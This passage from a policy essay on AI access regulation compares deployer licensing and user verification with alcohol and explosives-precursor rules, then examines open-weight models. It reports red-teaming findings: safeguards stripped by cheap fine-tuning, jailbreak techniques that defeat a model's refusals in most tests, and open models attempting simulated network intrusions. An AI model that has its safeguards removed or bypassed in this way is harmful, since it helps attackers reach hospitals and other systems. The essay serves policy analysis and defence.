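In Britain, members of the public also need the licence to possess or use these chemicals, according to the Home Office's *Licensing for home users of explosives precursors* (2014, last updated April 2026). Most alcohol law, by contrast, does not restrict what adults, and often teenagers, drink at home. Regulating home use of explosives precursors makes sense because a bomb made at home endangers people outside it.

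EU law on explosives precursors makes nearly the same distinction as the one between a deployer and an end user of an AI model. Under *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), an "economic operator" makes a precursor available to someone else, while a "professional user" acquires it only for their own use. Member states have some choice about access for the public. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists bans in most of them, including France, Italy and Poland, and licences in others, including Denmark, Ireland and the Netherlands.

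The duty to report may be the most useful part for AI. Some people who wanted precursors for bombs spread their purchases over time and bought in different ways so that no seller would notice a pattern. An AI user could divide an attack among several hosts, each of which would see only harmless requests. According to the European Parliament, EU countries have a national contact point that takes reports of suspicious sales at any hour. A similar office for AI could link reports from different hosts. It would also collect reports about many innocent people, so it would need strict limits on what hosts sent and how long it kept the information.

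The evidence that precursor rules work is encouraging but thin. The European Commission found that the supply of these chemicals had fallen under the EU's earlier rules, and that police in some countries had seen far fewer cases. In 2015 a shop's report of a suspicious purchase helped German police stop a planned attack on a cycle race in Frankfurt. But terrorists still obtained regulated chemicals, often without stealing them, and some shops did not know they were selling precursors. No study of these rules is equivalent to the alcohol studies that compare people just below and just above an age limit, so nobody can say how many attacks the rules prevented.

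Precursors are also easier to write rules for than AI because a given chemical is always the same substance, so a government can publish a list of chemicals and the concentrations at which the rules begin. Wybitul hopes that experts could divide dangerous knowledge in a similar way, and notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention already lists ingredients as well as finished weapons. But a question about proteins can take endless forms, and a classifier will get some of them wrong.

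### License the deployer, verify the user, or both

If responsibility belongs with whoever can best prevent a harm, as Curl and Rozenshtein argue, different products need different designs.

| Product | Who is mainly at risk | What someone has to check | Most suitable design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | The user | Age | License the deployer |
| Tool that suggests drug doses to doctors | Patients | Competence | Verify the user |
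| Model that can break into networks or help alter viruses | Strangers | Purpose, competence and conduct | Both |

Licensing only the deployer is closest to ordinary alcohol law. A company would need permission to offer the product and could lose it by failing an inspection, while its users would have no new legal duties. This works best when the harm falls mainly on the user and accumulates one person at a time, and when the deployer can observe the trait that determines who may have access. The government also wouldn't need to keep a register of everyone who uses AI.

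The main danger of making sellers enforce the rules is that companies become a private police force. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* examines American firms that regulators require to supervise other businesses. These firms write inspection rights into their contracts and must put pressure on businesses that break the rules. Van Loo thinks this could help regulators who are short of money, but warns that a badly designed system gives the firms broad, unaccountable authority. A deployer that fears losing its licence may turn away any customer who looks suspicious, and the customer may never learn why.

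Shevlane answers a similar worry about developers by separating the power to host a model from the power to decide who may use it. Governments or independent bodies could set the standards for access. He also suggests a shared platform that would host models for many developers and employ experts to make consistent decisions. This would help small companies that cannot afford their own checks, but it would also give one platform a great deal of power. A right of appeal would be useful under any of these arrangements.

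The best-known idea for verifying users is an "AI driver's licence". Under one proposal, people would have to take an online course on ethics and safety and pass a test before using an advanced system, which might take five to twelve hours in all. An international body such as the ISO, which publishes technical standards, would decide what the course had to cover. Independent organisations would issue the licences, and governments would inspect them. The proposal favours one permanent licence for all advanced systems and, for now, no background checks, to make the scheme cheap and quick to introduce.

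A test like this could reduce accidents, for example by teaching people not to trust a model's medical advice blindly or not to give an agent their bank password. It would do little against malice, because criminals can study for a test too. The British licence for explosives precursors is stricter in guarding against malice. It lasts at most three years, and some applicants who are or have been citizens of other countries must provide a certificate of good conduct, according to *Explosives precursors and poisons licence*, the Home Office's checklist for applicants.

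The proposal would also cover the wrong systems. It defines advanced AI by the EU's high-risk category, which depends largely on the field of use. A teacher who uses AI to mark essays would need the licence, but someone who asks a general chatbot about viruses might not. A definition based on dangerous capabilities would suit the proposal's purpose better.

The proposal also applies to companies, since deployers would have to check licences and could face penalties if they did not. Any online scheme needs this, because somebody has to refuse people who lack the credential. Verifying "only" the user means that any company may offer the tool as long as it checks the credential.

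Requiring users to hold a licence works best when the main danger is incompetent use and a trustworthy credential already exists. A company that sells a dosing tool could look up each doctor in the medical register, and the doctor could use the same credential with several companies. A compulsory course for the general public would keep out many people who only want help with a letter, and some of them would turn to foreign services that don't require a licence.

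Using both designs makes sense when a mistake could badly hurt strangers and neither a document nor a company's judgement is enough by itself. The deployer would need permission to offer the capability, and would have to keep records and report suspicious use. The user would have to prove their identity and a suitable purpose, and would commit an offence by lying about them. The developer would watch for patterns that no single deployer could see. This monitoring might also catch a user who was honest at first but whose purpose later changed.

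Doing both is also the most expensive choice, and the hardest on privacy. Wybitul suggests limiting the burden by asking for verification only when the model would otherwise refuse. Honest users then lose nothing, because they can still accept the refusal, or prove who they are and get an answer. But this protects users only if companies don't start refusing more once the checks exist. Wybitul's approach also doesn't stop attackers from combining harmless-looking questions, and stopping them would mean asking for proof on questions the model now answers freely. A government should probably accept that burden for a short list of capabilities, such as work on dangerous pathogens, but not for chatbots in general.

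## Why the split breaks down for open weights

Licensing deployers and verifying users both depend on a company that can turn customers away. When a developer publishes a model's weights, there may be no such company. A student can download the weights and run the model with free software on a rented machine. The student is then both deployer and end user, so a law with strict duties for deployers and light duties for users would impose both sets of duties on the same person.

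### What the developer gives up

None of the controls a host has after release, such as reading requests or closing accounts, work on a downloaded copy. A host can also fix a flaw for every customer overnight, but Tse and colleagues point out that a fix to an open model works only where the people running it choose to install it. Someone who finds the flaw useful will keep the old version.

Rules for labelling AI-made text and images have a similar weakness. South Korea requires the company behind an app to add the label, but a person who runs the model at home does so without such a company and can leave the label off.

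Publishing the weights also makes safety tests less informative. A developer tests one model before release. Other people then retrain it, merge it with other models, connect it to tools and post the results for others to change again. Toh and Jain argue that the original test reveals little about these modified versions, which nobody has to test before use.

Bengio and colleagues worry mainly about determined attackers, noting that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove a model's safeguards. But once a skilled team removes them and posts the altered copy, people with no special skill can download it. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), which updates the previous edition of Bengio's survey, people have already retrained numerous open models to perform harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards.

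Publishing one model can even make others less secure, because attackers can study it in private to find weaknesses that similar closed models share. Such study is harder when a host monitors how the model is used.

### Takeaway bottles and home brewing

Publishing weights at first looks like selling alcohol to take away, because the customer leaves with the product and the supplier cannot see what happens next. Sweden responds to this problem by setting a higher minimum age for buying alcohol in shops than in bars, and a government could likewise set stricter conditions for downloading a model than for using it online.

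The comparison with alcohol fails because a downloaded model can be used and copied without running out. A 20-year-old who buys vodka for younger friends has to return to Systembolaget for more, and the staff can refuse the sale each time. Someone who downloads a model doesn't have to return to the developer, and can give copies to others while keeping their own. A developer that lets the wrong person download a model may therefore have supplied everyone, while a shop that serves one minor by mistake has supplied a few teenagers at most.

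Restricted weights can leak quickly. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it approved. About a week later, somebody posted them where anyone could download them.

Weak beer stays weak after it is sold, so Finland can set its age limits by alcohol percentage. But someone with a model's weights may be able to remove its refusals or train it further in a dangerous skill, so a tier based on the model as published could soon be out of date.

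Home brewing is closer to open weights in one respect, because it involves no seller. In England, people may brew beer for their own use without a licence. Allowing this carries little risk because brewing takes equipment and several weeks, each batch is small, and the beer is seldom much stronger than beer from a shop. Distilling spirits, however, requires official approval even at home.

Someone who downloads a model receives a finished product that a company may have spent many millions of dollars making. They can use it as often as they like, whereas a home brewer has to make a new batch when the beer runs out. The equivalent of home brewing would be training a capable model from scratch, which hardly any private person can afford.

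The brewer's equipment does have a counterpart in the computers needed to run a large model. GLM-5.3, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, has 320 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary laptop. But this barrier does not last long. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

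### How easily safeguards come off

Toh and Jain describe an early study, from 2023, in which researchers undid the safety training of a large version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. Llama 2 was much weaker than today's models, and a developer could hope at the time that better safeguards would arrive before dangerous capabilities did.

In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that people could still remove safeguards from open-weight models within minutes, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). Researchers have designed some defences to survive retraining, but *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that several of these also fail.

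In 2026, testers often did not need to remove a model's safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely hindered its July tests of two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI then examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

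The figures for GLM-5.3 come from Anthropic, a competitor of its developer, Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic gains if customers think open models are dangerous, but the two government institutes, which have nothing to sell, found similar weaknesses in other open models. Part of the difference between GLM-5.3 and Claude may come from how much effort Z.ai put into safeguards, since a developer can train a model to refuse more firmly before publishing it.

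*The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that restricting open weights misses the real problem, because many hosted services also let customers retrain a model. Researchers undid the safeguards of an OpenAI model through the company's own service for less than 20 cents. Toh and Jain answer that a host can detect such an attempt and close the account, but nobody can do that for a downloaded copy. The objection still shows lawmakers that a host's retraining service needs as much supervision as its chatbot.

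Removing safeguards may also matter more as models improve. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that it increases dangerous capability more in larger models than in smaller ones.

### Safeguards meant to last

The most promising approach is for developers to filter dangerous material, such as detailed work on pathogens, out of the text used to train a model. A user who later removed the model's refusals would then get little dangerous information from it.

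In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on text filtered to remove some biology. The models resisted attempts to teach them that biology with up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. They were more than ten times as resistant as models with safeguards added after training, and filtering did not make them worse at unrelated tasks. Tse and colleagues consider filtering one of the most durable defences available.

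Filtering dangerous material out of training data has clear limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that it receives later, for example through a search tool. Researchers also do not yet know which training material produces which ability. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were far smaller than GLM-5.3. A group with enough data and computing power could presumably also teach a model what its developer left out.

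Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good general assistant, but much of the programming knowledge a model needs to attack software is also what it needs to repair it.

Other methods are less mature. Some developers try to remove knowledge from a trained model, but Tse and colleagues report that this tends to hide the knowledge instead, and that a little unrelated retraining can bring it back. A newer idea is to store certain abilities in separate parts of the model and leave those parts out of the published version, though researchers have shown this only at small scale. Encrypted weights that run only with permission might restore some of a host's control, but nobody has demonstrated them on a frontier model. *Beyond the Binary* recommends that developers treat this work as part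 of the responsibility of publishing weights.

### How far open models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

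The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, at the level of Claude Fable 5. In June the US government had barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Less than six months later, people in any country could download a model with about the same general score. The episode shows how short-lived an access restriction can be, although that score does not measure hacking skill, which had worried the officials.

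Other measures give somewhat different gaps. CAISI compared GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. Alexander Barry of Epoch AI did the same for GLM-5.3's cyber skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Measure | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Raschka | December 2026 | About 3 months |
| General ability, Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
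| General ability of GLM-5.2, CAISI | July 2026 | About 6 months |
| Cyber skills, AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber skills of GLM-5.3, Barry | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in cyber skills through most of 2025, so open models seem to have narrowed the gap somewhat. The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with published questions but 8 to 10 months on tests with secret ones. Perhaps the training data for some open models included the published questions or very similar ones. All these figures compare publicly available models, and the large companies may have stronger ones that they haven't released.

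A model's average performance can understate the risk to a defender, because a criminal can keep trying after failed attacks. In tests, Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target in 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 usually stalled about halfway through the 32 steps, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. AISI estimated that a long run of the same simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over a dollar with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the older Claude models that performed similarly to GLM-5.2. However, the simulation had no staff watching for intruders, so a well-defended network would be harder to attack.

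### The case for open weights

Supporters of open weights often talk about ownership. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) opens with a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. It then describes East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on phones with no signal, and a Swiss public consortium that published its model's weights, data and training code. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes that none of these groups asked permission and that their ownership "is the whole idea."

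Privacy is part of this case, since a user's data never has to leave their own machines. AISI adds that a provider cannot change or withdraw a model that somebody already has. This argument became stronger in June 2026, when Anthropic cut off Fable 5 to comply with the government's order. Every customer lost access at once, but a clinic running its own copy of an open model would have been unaffected. Developers and governments cannot recall an open model, which protects honest users from them as much as it protects criminals.

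Research depends on open weights too. They let outsiders look inside a model, repeat the developer's experiments and check the developer's safety claims, which a hosted service seldom allows. AISI's own transparency researchers rely on this access. Open weights also let smaller firms compete without first getting approval from OpenAI or Anthropic, or a place on a government list of trusted partners.

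Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both are probably right about different organisations, since Hugging Face employs people who can set up such a model quickly and most hospitals do not.

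### Measuring risk against what already exists

Many supporters also ask regulators to count only a release's "marginal risk", the risk it adds to what people can already obtain. If criminals can get the same help from a search engine or an older model, blocking a new one hurts honest users considerably and protects almost nobody. Tse and colleagues accept this principle but note that few evaluations make the comparison. Toh and Jain cite a 2024 US government review that found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, but advised officials to build the capacity to monitor them and act.

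The reply is that each release becomes part of the baseline against which a regulator judges the next one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new model raises the risk of a serious attack by 5% and that a regulator approves any increase below 10%. After ten releases the risk has risen by 63%, even though every release met the regulator's limit. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each release.

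How much an open model adds also depends on what counts as already available. GLM-5.3 adds little compared with Mythos Preview, which had similar abilities months earlier, but most criminals could not use Mythos Preview because Anthropic had given it only to chosen defenders. A fairer baseline is what a person without special access could already do, including by getting around a hosted model's safeguards. By that standard, GLM-5.3 probably added a good deal, while a less capable open model released the following week would add very little.

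### What could replace the missing seller

A government that cannot rely on a host has at least five other places to intervene.

| Control point | Act it regulates | Who can enforce it | How it fails across borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on release | Making and publishing a model | The government of the developer's country | A developer elsewhere publishes a similar model |
| Duties on sites that host weights | Passing on copies | The government where the site operates | Copies move to foreign sites or private file sharing |
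| Checks by cloud companies | Running a model on rented machines | The cloud company and its government | Users rent abroad or buy their own machines |
| Licence terms | Using and altering a model | The developer, through the courts | Foreign or anonymous users ignore the licence |
| Penalties for harmful use | The harmful act | Police and prosecutors | The offender lives in a country that will not extradite |

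**Conditions on release** are the strongest of the five, because few organisations can train a frontier model and the conditions apply before the first copy gets out. A regulator could require a developer to test the most dangerous version that a skilled team could make from the weights, since others may soon modify the version it publishes. Tse and colleagues would also set a lower limit on dangerous capabilities for open weights than for a hosted model.

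Z.ai applied a mild condition of this kind to itself. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners examined the model before Z.ai published it under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary barrier with the lasting registration rules of OpenAI and Anthropic.

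Tse and colleagues present the GLM-5.3 release as an example of good practice, but Z.ai helped write their framework. Two weeks may be enough for a few partners to test a model, but it is hardly enough for the world's hospitals and water companies to repair their software. The weak safeguards Anthropic found also suggest that a developer should not be the only judge of whether its model is ready.

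National rules don't bind developers in other countries. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable open models. An American ban would stop Amazon from publishing Ergo but would not stop Moonshot from publishing its models. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Conditions on release would be effective only if at least the United States and China agreed to them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) offers a little hope of agreement, since it calls managing the risks of open models an "area of mutual interest".

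**Sites that host weights.** Most people find open models on a few sites, such as Hugging Face, GitHub and China's ModelScope. A law could require these sites to check who downloads the most capable models and to remove copies altered for crime. This would hinder casual users, much as a refusal at the nearest shop does, but the LLaMA leak shows why it would not stop determined ones. Checks would also slow millions of legitimate downloads, so a government should limit them to the few models dangerous enough to justify them.

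People who cannot afford the hardware for a large model have to rent it, and a cloud company could check their identity and report suspicious customers. If the company offers the model as a ready-made service, it can also install filters, which puts the customer back under hosted access. If it only rents out machines, it usually cannot see what customers are doing with them, and inspecting their activity would take away the privacy that many of them want. A rule that applied only to large rentals would miss a lot, because the runs in AISI's simulated network cost so little. Cloud checks are therefore most useful against people who want to retrain a very large model or run thousands of copies, and least useful once models with similar abilities can run on a home computer.

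A developer can forbid harmful uses in the licence and sue those who break it. A company with an office and a reputation will probably comply, but a criminal willing to break into a hospital's network will not worry about breaching copyright. Tse and colleagues add that when people post altered versions of a model, the new page often omits the original restrictions, so even an honest user may never see them.

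Penalties for harmful use resemble the ban on drink-driving, which applies wherever the driver got the drink. Fraud and hacking are already crimes in most countries, whichever model the offender used. Offenders are hard to catch, however, because an open model leaves no records with a host. Kraakman's case for gatekeepers starts from cases where penalties on wrongdoers fail, and the worst users of open models are a clear example.

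A government could also punish possession, as some do with explosives precursors. In 2025 the British government proposed making it a crime to possess an AI tool designed to produce images of child sexual abuse. Such a law suits a tool with no legitimate use, but it would be a poor fit for a general model, because security engineers and thieves can use the same file.

### How the EU treats open models

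The EU's AI Act focuses on release. Providers of general-purpose models normally have to write technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. They are exempt from this if they publish the model under a free and open licence, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material.

The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers must evaluate these models, test them against attack, report serious incidents and protect them from theft, whether or not the weights are open. Toh and Jain warn that computing power becomes a poorer guide to capability as training grows more efficient, so a dangerous open model could stay below the threshold.

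Someone who alters a model can become its provider if the change significantly affects what the model can do or the risk it poses. The European Commission's guidelines suggest looking for changes that used at least a third as much computing as training the original model. This threshold makes sense for a company that builds a much stronger model out of an older one, but it works poorly for safeguard removal. Removing safeguards takes only a tiny fraction of the original computing, so the person who makes a model most dangerous may never count as its provider.

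The Act also lets the Commission have a model withdrawn from the market. This can end the use of a hosted model in Europe. It can also stop the provider of an open model from offering new downloads, but it does not affect the copies people already have. Providers must report serious incidents, but the provider of an open model may learn of one only from the news. The Act places no duties on a person who runs a model at home for personal reasons.

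This leaves the EU with reasonable conditions on publishing large models but very little control after publication. Even those conditions are hard to enforce against a foreign developer with no staff, property or customers in Europe.

### How long hosted tiers stay useful

Once a comparable open model exists, a hosted tier can no longer keep that capability from determined people, but it may already have given defenders time to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, and GLM-5.3's weights appeared at the end of August. Fasano and colleagues report that in the meantime the trusted defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Barry's longer estimate of the gap suggests that GLM-5.3 may not quite equal Mythos Preview, in which case the defenders had slightly more time.

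AISI calls this gap preparation time, and on current evidence it lasts roughly four to seven months for hacking skills. Finding 10,000 flaws in that time is not enough, because the repairs also have to reach users quickly. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Publishing a repair can therefore increase the danger for a short time, until users receive it.

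A writer for Lawfare concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should work on securing their own and companies' systems instead. The security advice is sound, but the tiers are still useful because they give governments time to follow it. Closed models also keep improving, so each new one starts another delay before open-weight models catch up.

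Restricting access to an older capability is harder to defend. If anyone can download a model that writes code to demonstrate a software flaw, a host that refuses the same request mostly inconveniences honest engineers. Some of them may turn to open models with weaker safeguards, as some Swedish 18- and 19-year-olds seem to have turned to home-brewed and smuggled alcohol while Systembolaget would not serve them. The refusal still stops people who are curious or angry but not determined enough to set up a model themselves. A host could reasonably relax these restrictions in stages as open models catch up, and keep its strictest checks for what only the newest models can do.

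Tiers for biology might stay useful for longer. If developers of open models filter dangerous material out of their training data, those models could lag much further behind in work on pathogens than they do in general ability. That extra lag would matter a great deal where a single disaster could do most of the harm. But it depends on every leading open developer filtering its data. AISI also warns that its measurements of the gap in cyber skills do not apply to other capabilities.
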